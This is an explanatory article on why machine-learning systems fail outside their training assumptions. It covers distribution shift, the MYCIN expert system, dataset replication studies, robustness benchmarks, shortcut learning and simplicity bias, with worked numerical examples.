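# Why AI systems fail outside their training assumptions, and what this means for safety-critical use

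## What brittleness is and what a trained system assumes

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it performs well inside some bounds and poorly outside them. The term is older than today's systems, but most current discussion concerns machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. These programs detect pedestrians for cars, read medical scans and pick out vehicles in military imagery. They rely on assumptions about their inputs that often nobody has written down. When an assumption fails, the program usually still produces an answer that looks like any other.

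In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020), the engineer Mary Cummings wrote that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". She kept the wording in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). In her examples, speech software recognises a sentence from a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. A driverless car loses track of the lane when snow covers part of the markings, or cannot read a traffic sign because a branch hangs across it.

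In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) split brittleness into the claims that a system works very well within its bounds and that it breaks readily beyond them. He doubted both for deep neural networks, the many-layered mathematical functions behind most modern machine learning. He challenged the first claim with image classification, then one of the field's most praised results. The best programs put the right label first for somewhat under 90% of photographs, even though the photographs were of exactly the kind they were built for. That error rate is orders of magnitude higher than safety-critical industries normally certify. His own tests also cast doubt on the second claim, suggesting that accuracy declines gradually rather than suddenly as images get worse. The accuracy figure dates from 2020, but both claims still need to be measured, and either could be false for a particular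 system.

### Training on examples, and testing on more of them

Suppose engineers want a program that tells bears from dogs in photographs. They collect photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and people attach the correct answer $y_i$ to each. The program itself is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for a large set of adjustable numbers. At the start these numbers are arbitrary and the answers are guesses. A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong each answer is, and training adjusts $\theta$, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average loss:

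$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This formula scores $\theta$ only by its average loss, so two settings with the same average loss count as equally good, even if one tracks the bear's shape and the other tracks something else in the picture.

This changes what engineers can check in advance. Lohn gives the example of an automatic brake. In ordinary software, a designer decides how the car should respond to each radar reading and speed, and colleagues can review those decisions in the code. With a learned brake, nobody has made those decisions explicitly, and the program determines the response on the road, after testing and certification are over. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly notes that an ordinary component has a written specification, while a learned component's specification is its set of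 training examples. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

The training distribution, written $p(x, y)$, is the population of inputs and correct answers from which the examples came. To measure how well a program has learned it, engineers set aside some of the examples before training, perhaps a tenth, and count the program's errors on them afterwards. This held-out test catches memorisation, a serious fault. A program that had only memorised its training photographs would do badly on new ones, so a high held-out score is evidence of learning.

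However, the score estimates the error rate under $p$, and it carries over to later use only if future samples follow the same distribution, $P_{\text{test}}(X,Y) = P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) attributes this condition to classical learning theory. Lohn notes that engineers almost always draw the held-out examples at random from the same set of samples as the training examples. This makes the condition true for the held-out test, so the test cannot show whether it will hold in later use.

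The National Academies describe a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. If most of the bear photographs in a collection have snow in them, a random split puts snowy bears in both the training and held-out sets, so the rule "snow means bear" scores about as well on one as on the other. Adding more photographs from the same collection to the held-out set would only make the estimate of that score more precise. To expose the dependence on snow, someone has to think of looking for a bear on grass and then find one. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like the snow, which predicts the answer in the training data but not in the conditions that matter.

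### What has to stay the same

A small change can make a system fail. The National Academies describe a learned controller for racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat it after the racetrack changed slightly. What counts as a change depends on what stayed the same across the training examples.

The most obvious assumption is that the population stays the same. Suppose developers train a medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and a hospital that mostly treats military veterans or rural patients then buys it. The National Academies explain that error rates rise because training achieves a low average error by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and cases that were rare at the first hospital may be common at the second. The effect can also depend on the direction of the move. *Detecting and Remediating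 Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) reports that models transferred successfully from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way.

A trained system also assumes the same sensor and point of view as in training. Models trained on images from one MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from other machines, although the anatomy is the same. Cummings gives the example of a motorcycle lying on the road after an accident, which a vision system may not recognise as a motorcycle.

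A classifier also depends on a list of possible answers, which its designers fix before training. If a chest X-ray classifier is given an image of a disease that nobody had described when the list was drawn up, it will label it as one of the diseases on the list, unless the designers built in some way to abstain. The National Academies call settings like this open worlds. New kinds of object, vehicle or illness appear in them even when the system is operating exactly where its makers intended.

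Conditions may also change where a system is already in use. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a model trained to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and then applied to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model misses one more of the 11 than it would have among patients from the earlier period and raises 7 more false alarms among the other 89. COVID-19 brought a much faster change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before the first local case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. The study did not check the alerts against diagnoses. The hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients,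 and those who remained may have been sicker, so the figures show that the model's inputs had changed but not how many of the new alerts were mistakes.

The remaining assumption is that nobody chooses inputs to cause errors. When somebody does, inputs that would almost never occur by chance become likely. Cummings cites researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a vision algorithm to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Lohn treats such attacks as a special case of unfamiliar input but, for certification, as a partly separate problem, observing that snow does not change how it falls to interfere with an algorithm.

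### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe all these changes with one inequality. If $p(x,y)$ is the training distribution and $q(x,y)$ the distribution that the system meets in use, then there is a distribution shift whenever $p(x,y) \neq q(x,y)$, which is the definition in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025). The kinds of shift come from splitting the joint distribution into factors, which can be done in two ways:

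$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ measures how common each input is, $p(y)$ how common each correct answer is, $p(y \mid x)$ how probable each answer is given the input, and $p(x \mid y)$ how probable each input is given the answer. Each standard shift changes one factor in a pair, either $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)$ and $p(x \mid y)$, and leaves the other unchanged. The definitions below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025). The examples about social media and news come from the first paper.

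| Shift | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A model trained on posts from one social media platform sorts posts from another |
| Label shift (also prior probability shift) | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A disease looks the same on a scan, but far fewer patients have it |
| Concept shift (also concept drift) | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | A newspaper in another town sorts the same articles into "local" and "world" |

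Label shift is easy to underrate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. Half the patients in the training data are ill, so by Bayes' rule a patient with the shadow is ill with probability $0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05)$, about 89 per cent. The clinic that uses the system screens the general public, of whom only 5 per cent are ill, so the probability there is $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095)$, about 30 per cent. The system still reports 89 per cent, which is wrong for the clinic's patients even though neither the disease nor the scanner has changed.

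Under covariate shift, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so the best possible rule does too. The usual explanation for why performance still suffers, given briefly in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, is that training does not find that rule. It finds one that does well on average over the training inputs, and mistakes in thinly covered regions barely affect its average error until the inputs move there. In the extreme case, the inputs move to places where the training distribution has no examples at all. These inputs are out-of-distribution in the plainest sense, and the textbook categories of shift become hard to apply to them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that existing definitions of a change in $p(y \mid x)$ are ill-defined when the sets of training and new inputs do not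 match. The training data fix no value of $p(y \mid x)$ for an $x$ that they could never contain, so they cannot settle whether the rule "stayed the same".

A new scanner or a new group of patients changes the inputs, so a hospital can in principle detect the change by monitoring the inputs alone. Pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so the hospital needs the correct answers to detect it. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* notes that these answers arrive late or never when a system is in use.

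### MYCIN and the missing patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was already calling expert systems "brittle" in the early 1980s, so the problem did not begin with neural networks. Expert systems were programs that held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used the word to mean that these programs are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. The definitions from Cummings and Lohn do not include the second point, which may matter most to a user.

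McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about the patient, the suspected organisms, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and accepted only single words or standard phrases as answers. Each rule paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out if the pattern matched the facts gathered so far. A chain of these actions ended in a recommended course of antibiotics. McCarthy reported that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and on a par with experts in bacterial disease.

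MYCIN's rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but they had no terms for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy gives the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, for whom MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that, because the damaged intestines drain fluid from the body while the antibiotic is still working. Any physician knows to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without a prognosis or any way to represent two processes happening at once.

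MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when given a bacterium that was not on its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after the program was finished. This failure was visible, so the doctor knew to look elsewhere, whereas the cholera advice came out in the same form as good advice.

The experts McCarthy asked disagreed about whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors. Some would have accepted it if somebody kept its knowledge current. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy himself thought the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether the program needed any as well. This arrangement works as long as the physician has the ability and the time to catch a bad answer.

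### Failing on new inputs, and failing from shallowness

The cholera system failed because it had no real grasp of its subject, but that may not explain brittleness in general. The corresponding charge against learned systems is that they have a shallow representation, meaning an internal encoding built on surface regularities. ("Shallow" here does not refer to the number of layers in a network.) Cummings defines brittleness as a failure to generalise, attributes it to how the algorithms learn, and calls deep learning "quite shallow" because it detects patterns without any sense of causality.

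She may well be right about many systems, but showing that a system fails on new inputs does not show that shallowness is the cause. The National Academies list several reasons why learned vision systems make mistakes, and reliance on spurious cues, such as the snow behind the bears, is only one. Others are gaps in the training data, rare cases losing out to common ones, boxes and labels that people drew wrongly, and images that contain too little information for anyone because of fog or distance. The screening clinic is a clearer example, because even a program with a perfect account of how the disease shows up on a scan would be wrong there if it kept the old estimate of how many patients are ill.

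A high score under familiar conditions is also a poor guide, because a system can achieve it while encoding very little about the subject. MYCIN, for example, matched the experts within its scope without any notion of illness. Engineers need to know which fault a system has before they can repair it. If the problem is fog, they can add another sensor, and if the data has a gap, they can add the missing examples. But a program that has learned to identify bears by the snow around them will not improve with more photographs of bears in winter.

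## How far performance falls when inputs change

Suppose a detector searches aerial photographs for one type of vehicle. It flags 95 per cent of the vehicles of that type (its sensitivity) and passes over 95 per cent of everything else (its specificity). The engineers try it on 10,000 objects, half of them targets. It flags 4,750 targets and 250 other objects, so 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. This share is its precision. In the field, only one object in a hundred is a target. Out of 10,000 objects, the detector now flags 95 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 others, and its precision drops to 95 in 590, about 16 per cent. With $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $\pi$ for the share of targets,

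$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

This is label shift, as at the screening clinic. The detector has not changed and its accuracy is 95 per cent in both places, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy would miss that five in six alarms in the field are false. To get back to 95 per cent precision there, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.95 per cent, or one false alarm per 2,000 other objects instead of one per 20.

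Arithmetic is enough here because the example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. For most other changes, somebody has to measure the fall.

### A new test set for ImageNet

One of the mildest changes in inputs is a new test set made in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the original source, the photo site Flickr, in a similar period and paid online workers to select those that matched each label, using the original instructions. They then tested classifiers from a decade of research on 10,000 new images.

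Every model's accuracy fell. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, a much older network, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the falls ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points. The sampling error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point, which is too small to explain these falls.

Another suspect was the old test set itself, because researchers had spent years adjusting their models to score well on it. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but the models with the highest original scores lost the least. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. (A constant loss shared by all models would still fit these figures, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.)

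The remaining explanation was the choice of images. The team knew what share of workers had selected each candidate picture as an example of its class, and built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool. On pictures that 73 per cent of workers had selected on average, close to the figure for the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower when the average was 85 per cent, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93 per cent. A detail of data cleaning therefore shifted accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the whole range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

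Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching of new images to old ones was biased. They measured the selection shares again and corrected for the bias, which left only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The models still lost 11.7 points, but most of the fall came from the new images being harder to recognise than Recht and colleagues had thought. Images that are harder for models may not be harder for people. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found no significant change in human accuracy on the new images that gave the models the most trouble.

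### New hospitals, cameras and regions

The changes that matter in practice are usually larger. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications, most divided by where the data came from. For example, a model is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. The table gives half of the results.

| Task | What is new | Score on familiar data | Score on new data |
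|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs from automatic cameras | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images, worst region | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing program code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The scores are percentage accuracies, except for the animal scores, which give rare and common species equal weight.

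Scores can fall on new inputs partly because those inputs are harder. The wheat model was trained on European fields, and wheat may grow more densely elsewhere, which would make the task harder for any model. To separate the two effects, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the new countries and tested both models there. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so the first model's lack of training data from those countries accounts for the gap. They did the same for the satellite images. The hospital figures in the table compare held-out slides from the training hospitals with slides from the new one, so some of that gap could reflect harder slides. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

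Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because performance dropped on them. They examined but excluded shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as using object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations or rating online reviews from different years. The benchmark therefore shows that a new hospital or camera can lower a model's performance by 16 to 23 points, but not how often a change causes a drop that large.

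### When a good score at home predicts a good score elsewhere

A buyer who cannot test a system under new conditions might hope to use its score under the old ones to predict how far its performance will fall. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) investigated this with more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks. It plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted distribution.

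For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the new ImageNet test set, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog and 0.984 for the satellite images. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. Models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the shifted data, though nearly all of them did worse there than on the original data.

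The line is straight only after a rescaling of both axes, and a simple model from the same paper shows where it could come from. Imagine two classes of input as two round clouds of points, with a classifier that draws a flat boundary between them. Under the new conditions, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and their centres also shift in some random direction. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the data have many dimensions, then

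$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before})$$

With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a model with 80 per cent accuracy drops to about 72 per cent, and one with 99 per cent drops to about 95. The better model loses fewer points, but its errors increase fivefold, compared with 1.4 times for the weaker model. A small drop from a very high score can therefore be more serious for a safety engineer, who has to budget for errors.

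The formula depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the classifier. If an opponent who knows the classifier picks the direction, the relationship can fail, and models with equal scores on the original data can perform very differently on the shifted data.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions that involved no opponent, including the tumour data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

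Another exception was plain random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. Pictures vary much more in some respects than in others, but this noise is equally strong in all of them. It can therefore hide faint patterns that some models rely on more than others do. Giving the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures raised $R^2$ to 0.93. Results for the wildlife cameras were mixed, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for the rest.

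A higher score on familiar data is thus a reason to prefer one model to another for some shifts, but buyers cannot yet use the theory to predict which shifts those are. A hospital that chose among the tumour models by these scores could have ended up with one that did no better than chance on unfamiliar data.

### Lohn's degraded photographs

Two-condition comparisons like these do not show what happens in between. Accuracy might fall steadily as conditions get worse, or it might hold up for a while and then drop suddenly, as the word "brittle" suggests. Lohn tested this by degrading images in small steps.

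He took 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random and altered them in ten ways. He used three kinds of blur (Gaussian, average and motion) and three kinds of noise (Gaussian, speckle, and salt-and-pepper, which scatters black and white dots). He also darkened the photographs, brightened them, covered part of each with one large patch, and covered about the same area with many small patches. Each alteration came in ten strengths, from slight but noticeable to severe. At the highest strength, the Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the single patch measured 150 pixels a side. He then tested five standard networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) on the altered photographs without retraining them.

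Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. It fell more steeply under some other changes. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area, which is a problem for cameras in falling snow. No network was best under every change. The two VGG networks held up comparatively well when images became darker or brighter, as did Inception and Xception against noise. Lohn concluded that performance falls off gradually, in a way "not so starkly different from humans".

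He supported this with published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser whose developers had tested people on the same recordings. The figures show the percentage of words that were wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read newspaper text (1992 set) | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| LibriSpeech, other | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9 | 4.9 |
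| Commonwealth accents | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| European accents | 18.4 | 12.8 |
| Indian accents | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6 | 31.3 |

Performance doesn't collapse for either humans or the machine, and Lohn considers the two declines comparable. The table also allows a less favorable interpretation, since human errors rise by a factor of about 2.4 between newspaper text and real background noise, while the machine's rise by a factor of seven. Lohn also points out that the machine's training data could have contained Indian accents and similar noise, so these recordings may not have been very unfamiliar to it.

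The image experiment has a larger gap, because Lohn did not test people on the degraded photographs. He also used a narrower range of strengths for speckle and salt-and-pepper noise because, he said, these troubled the networks more than people. This is reasonable for drawing readable curves, but it leaves out conditions in which people would probably have done much better than the networks. Lohn mentions an earlier comparison by Geirhos and colleagues in which people outperformed machines on most manipulations.

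His curves are also averages over 1,000 photographs. The answer for one photograph can change from right to wrong at a single step, and the average will still slope gently if different photographs change at different steps. A driver or a radiologist sees images one at a time, so a gradual curve does not mean they will get a warning before the system gets one wrong.

The main limitation of testing with blur, noise and patches is that they are mild kinds of change, even at high strength. They only remove information from a picture and leave its subject and viewpoint the same. They can also be increased gradually, while a move to a new hospital has no obvious halfway point, so a gradual decline under blur is weak evidence of how a system will perform there.

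### What newer models find easy and hard

Image models have become better at handling blur and noise since 2020, partly because these corruptions are no longer new to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge web image datasets used to train current models already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. A high score on ImageNet-C, the standard test of such corruptions, may therefore show only that a model was trained on the same corruptions.

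They designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles, each a different photograph, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They applied these at five strengths to pictures from 16 everyday categories and tested 58 vision models, along with the general-purpose systems GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested people, which Lohn had not done. In a darkened laboratory, 19 students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose a category.

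Models that had performed similarly on older tests now scored very differently, and the best of them matched or beat the best people. This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that machine vision must fail on anything new, and it reverses the earlier results, in which people did better. But the task was to recognise a single object at a brief glance, and Li and colleagues deliberately used artificial distortions, so we can infer little from this about performance in clinics or on roads.

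Current models still have trouble when a picture's geometry changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. On MMBench, a general test of picture understanding, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by only 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. Flipping the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded alterations at full strength.

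The largest falls, of up to 34 points, came from enlarging and resampling the image or warping it elastically. No alteration at its lowest strength lowered any model's performance by more than 10.8 points, so the paper goes too far in presenting these larger changes as mild disturbances. Still, image software routinely resizes pictures, and few engineers would consider this a change in operating conditions.

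Molmo2-8B, one of the 11 models, answered 88.4 per cent of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures, 54.5 per cent under the worst alteration and 40.0 per cent with no pictures. The worst alteration therefore removed about 70 per cent of the benefit of seeing the picture. Falls were much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of professional knowledge, because even clean pictures added only 7 to 17 points there. A small drop can therefore mean either that a model copes well with bad images or that it was barely using them.

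For most of these models, between about 65 and 90 per cent of the mild alterations lowered scores by one point or less. Failures were rare but large, and neither how strong an alteration looked nor the size of the model predicted them well. Lohn's conclusion therefore needs qualifying. Accuracy may decline smoothly as any one alteration gets stronger, but a tester who tries a dozen alterations and sees only gradual declines may have missed one that causes a large drop. Saxena and colleagues used only openly available models with at most 30 billion parameters, and larger commercial systems may do better.

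There is less evidence on how performance falls when the subject matter changes. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, says that a model with strong scores on ordinary tests may still degrade sharply on medical images, charts, documents, screenshots and unusual lighting or viewpoints, but it gives no figures for the drops. For satellite imagery, *RemoteShield* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested multimodal models with realistic disturbances to the image and the written request together. A user in the field could easily submit a hazy picture with a hurriedly typed question.

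## Why training settles on shallow features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to classify the objects by their location instead of their appearance.

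At least three rules solve the original task. A program can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. As with the snow behind the bears, neither the training loss nor a held-out test can separate these rules. Nothing in the examples makes shape the intended rule, though most people would say it is. The network's design affects which rule training finds. This one had separate weights for every pixel, which makes location easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, would have ruled out the location shortcut.

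Animals also rely on shallow features. Geirhos and colleagues recount that rats, which have crude colour vision at best, seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

A core feature is a cue that stays tied to the right answer when conditions change, such as the shape of the star. It can still be the less accurate cue in the training data. Take an invented task with two equally common answers, $+1$ and $-1$. A core feature $c$ agrees with the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut $s$ agrees 95 per cent of the time. The two are independent given the answer, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other any more likely. The best possible rule adds up the evidence from both, weighting each by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

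$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}\,c + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,s \approx 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$$

The rule outputs $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. When the two features disagree, the score always takes the shortcut's sign because the shortcut has the larger weight. The core feature affects only how far the score is from zero.

The table shows what happens when the shortcut's link to the answer changes after training. The last column adds a second core feature, also 90 per cent accurate and independent of the others.

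| Shortcut in use | Best rule from training, accuracy | Core feature alone | Best rule with two core features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees 95% of the time, as in training | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Random | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Reversed, agrees 5% of the time | 5% | 90% | 82% |

Training has worked correctly here, because it has found the most accurate rule for the training distribution. An engineer who wanted the rule in the third column would have to accept a five-point drop in held-out accuracy. The last column is more encouraging, because two core features can override the shortcut when they agree. Several good cues in a dataset therefore make a model less likely to rely on a bad one, provided that training uses them all.

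### Texture, camera sites and backgrounds

Researchers cannot read off the weights as easily when a model works with photographs. They have to test it on images in which two cues point to different answers and see which cue its answer matches.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this with software that redraws one picture in the style of another. They made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Four standard networks had classified all the source images correctly, so they could recognise both the cat and the elephant. People saw the same images for 0.3 seconds each, with neutral instructions. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1 per cent of the time, VGG-16 17.2 per cent, GoogLeNet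 31.2 per cent and AlexNet 42.9 per cent.

Networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture partly because texture is nearly enough to classify its pictures. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of the pictures, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary version. The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. The patch network reached only 10.0 per cent on this collection, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79.0 per cent. That training also raised the ordinary network's share of shape answers on the cat-and-elephant images from 22 to 81 per cent. The same architecture can thus learn either cue, but training on the original photographs did little to favour shape.

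Accuracy on the wildlife photographs in *WILDS* drops at new camera sites, but that result doesn't identify which cue causes the drop. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, had already tried to separate the effect of the animal from that of its surroundings. Their cameras stood at 20 fixed sites in the American Southwest, so the background at each site hardly changed. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites had an error rate of 19.1 per cent on pictures taken at those sites on other days, and 41.0 per cent on pictures from nine new sites.

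When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error fell to 8.1 per cent at familiar sites and 19.6 per cent at new ones. Cropping more than halved the error at both, but the ratio of new-site to familiar-site error rose from 2.2 to 2.4. The background is therefore only part of the explanation. A cropped picture still shows the lighting and viewpoint of its site, and some scenery around the animal. The researchers also report that a commercial labelling service returned "cow" with 99 per cent confidence for a cow in a pasture. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included water and seashore but no cow. The example is memorable but rests on only a handful of pictures. The camera photographs have remained more useful as evidence, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses them to test recognition across regions.

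Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of background more cleanly in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined photographs of birds with separate photographs of scenery, so that waterbirds mostly appeared against water and landbirds mostly against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 learned to label every training picture correctly, including those 56. Its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on new pictures with the same mix, but only 60.0 per cent on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

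A strong penalty on large weights and early stopping, two standard ways to keep a network from memorising, made this worse when the aim was still a low average loss.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Early end to training | 93.8 | 6.7 |

These networks could no longer fit every picture and failed on the rare ones, like the medical systems that do worse on uncommon patients. Sagawa and colleagues found the same gap in other tasks. A classifier of hair colour in celebrity portraits, where few of the blond people were men, scored 94.8 per cent on average and 41.1 per cent on its worst group. A language model classified whether two sentences contradict each other, after training on data in which words such as "never" were a strong sign of contradiction. It scored 82.5 per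 cent on average and 65.7 per cent on its worst group. Some training methods protect the rare groups, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of those it compared lost notable accuracy when the mix of bird species within the rare groups changed.

The two-feature example does not explain the bird pictures, because in that example the shortcut was more accurate than the core feature. In the bird pictures, the bird alone determines the label, and the background sometimes doesn't match it. A rule based on the bird would have had a lower error, so something other than accuracy must have led the model to rely on the background.

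### Simplicity bias

One possible reason is that training finds simple rules before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour works for almost every animal except polar bears, while a rule based on shape works in nearly all cases but is more complicated.

To test this, they built artificial data in which each feature is a single number, and counted a feature as simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight cuts to separate the two classes with it. A linear feature needs one cut, because one class has positive values and the other negative. A banded feature needs four or six, because the classes alternate in five or seven bands. Either kind of feature predicts the answer perfectly on its own.

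Networks trained on data with both linear and banded features used only the linear feature. Shah and colleagues showed this by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which destroys its link to the answer and leaves everything else unchanged. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling every banded feature did not change their answers, even when there were 249 banded features and one linear one. The networks were able to learn the banded features, and reached 100 per cent accuracy with them once the linear feature was removed.

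The result also held for images. The team placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four well-known image networks learned only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

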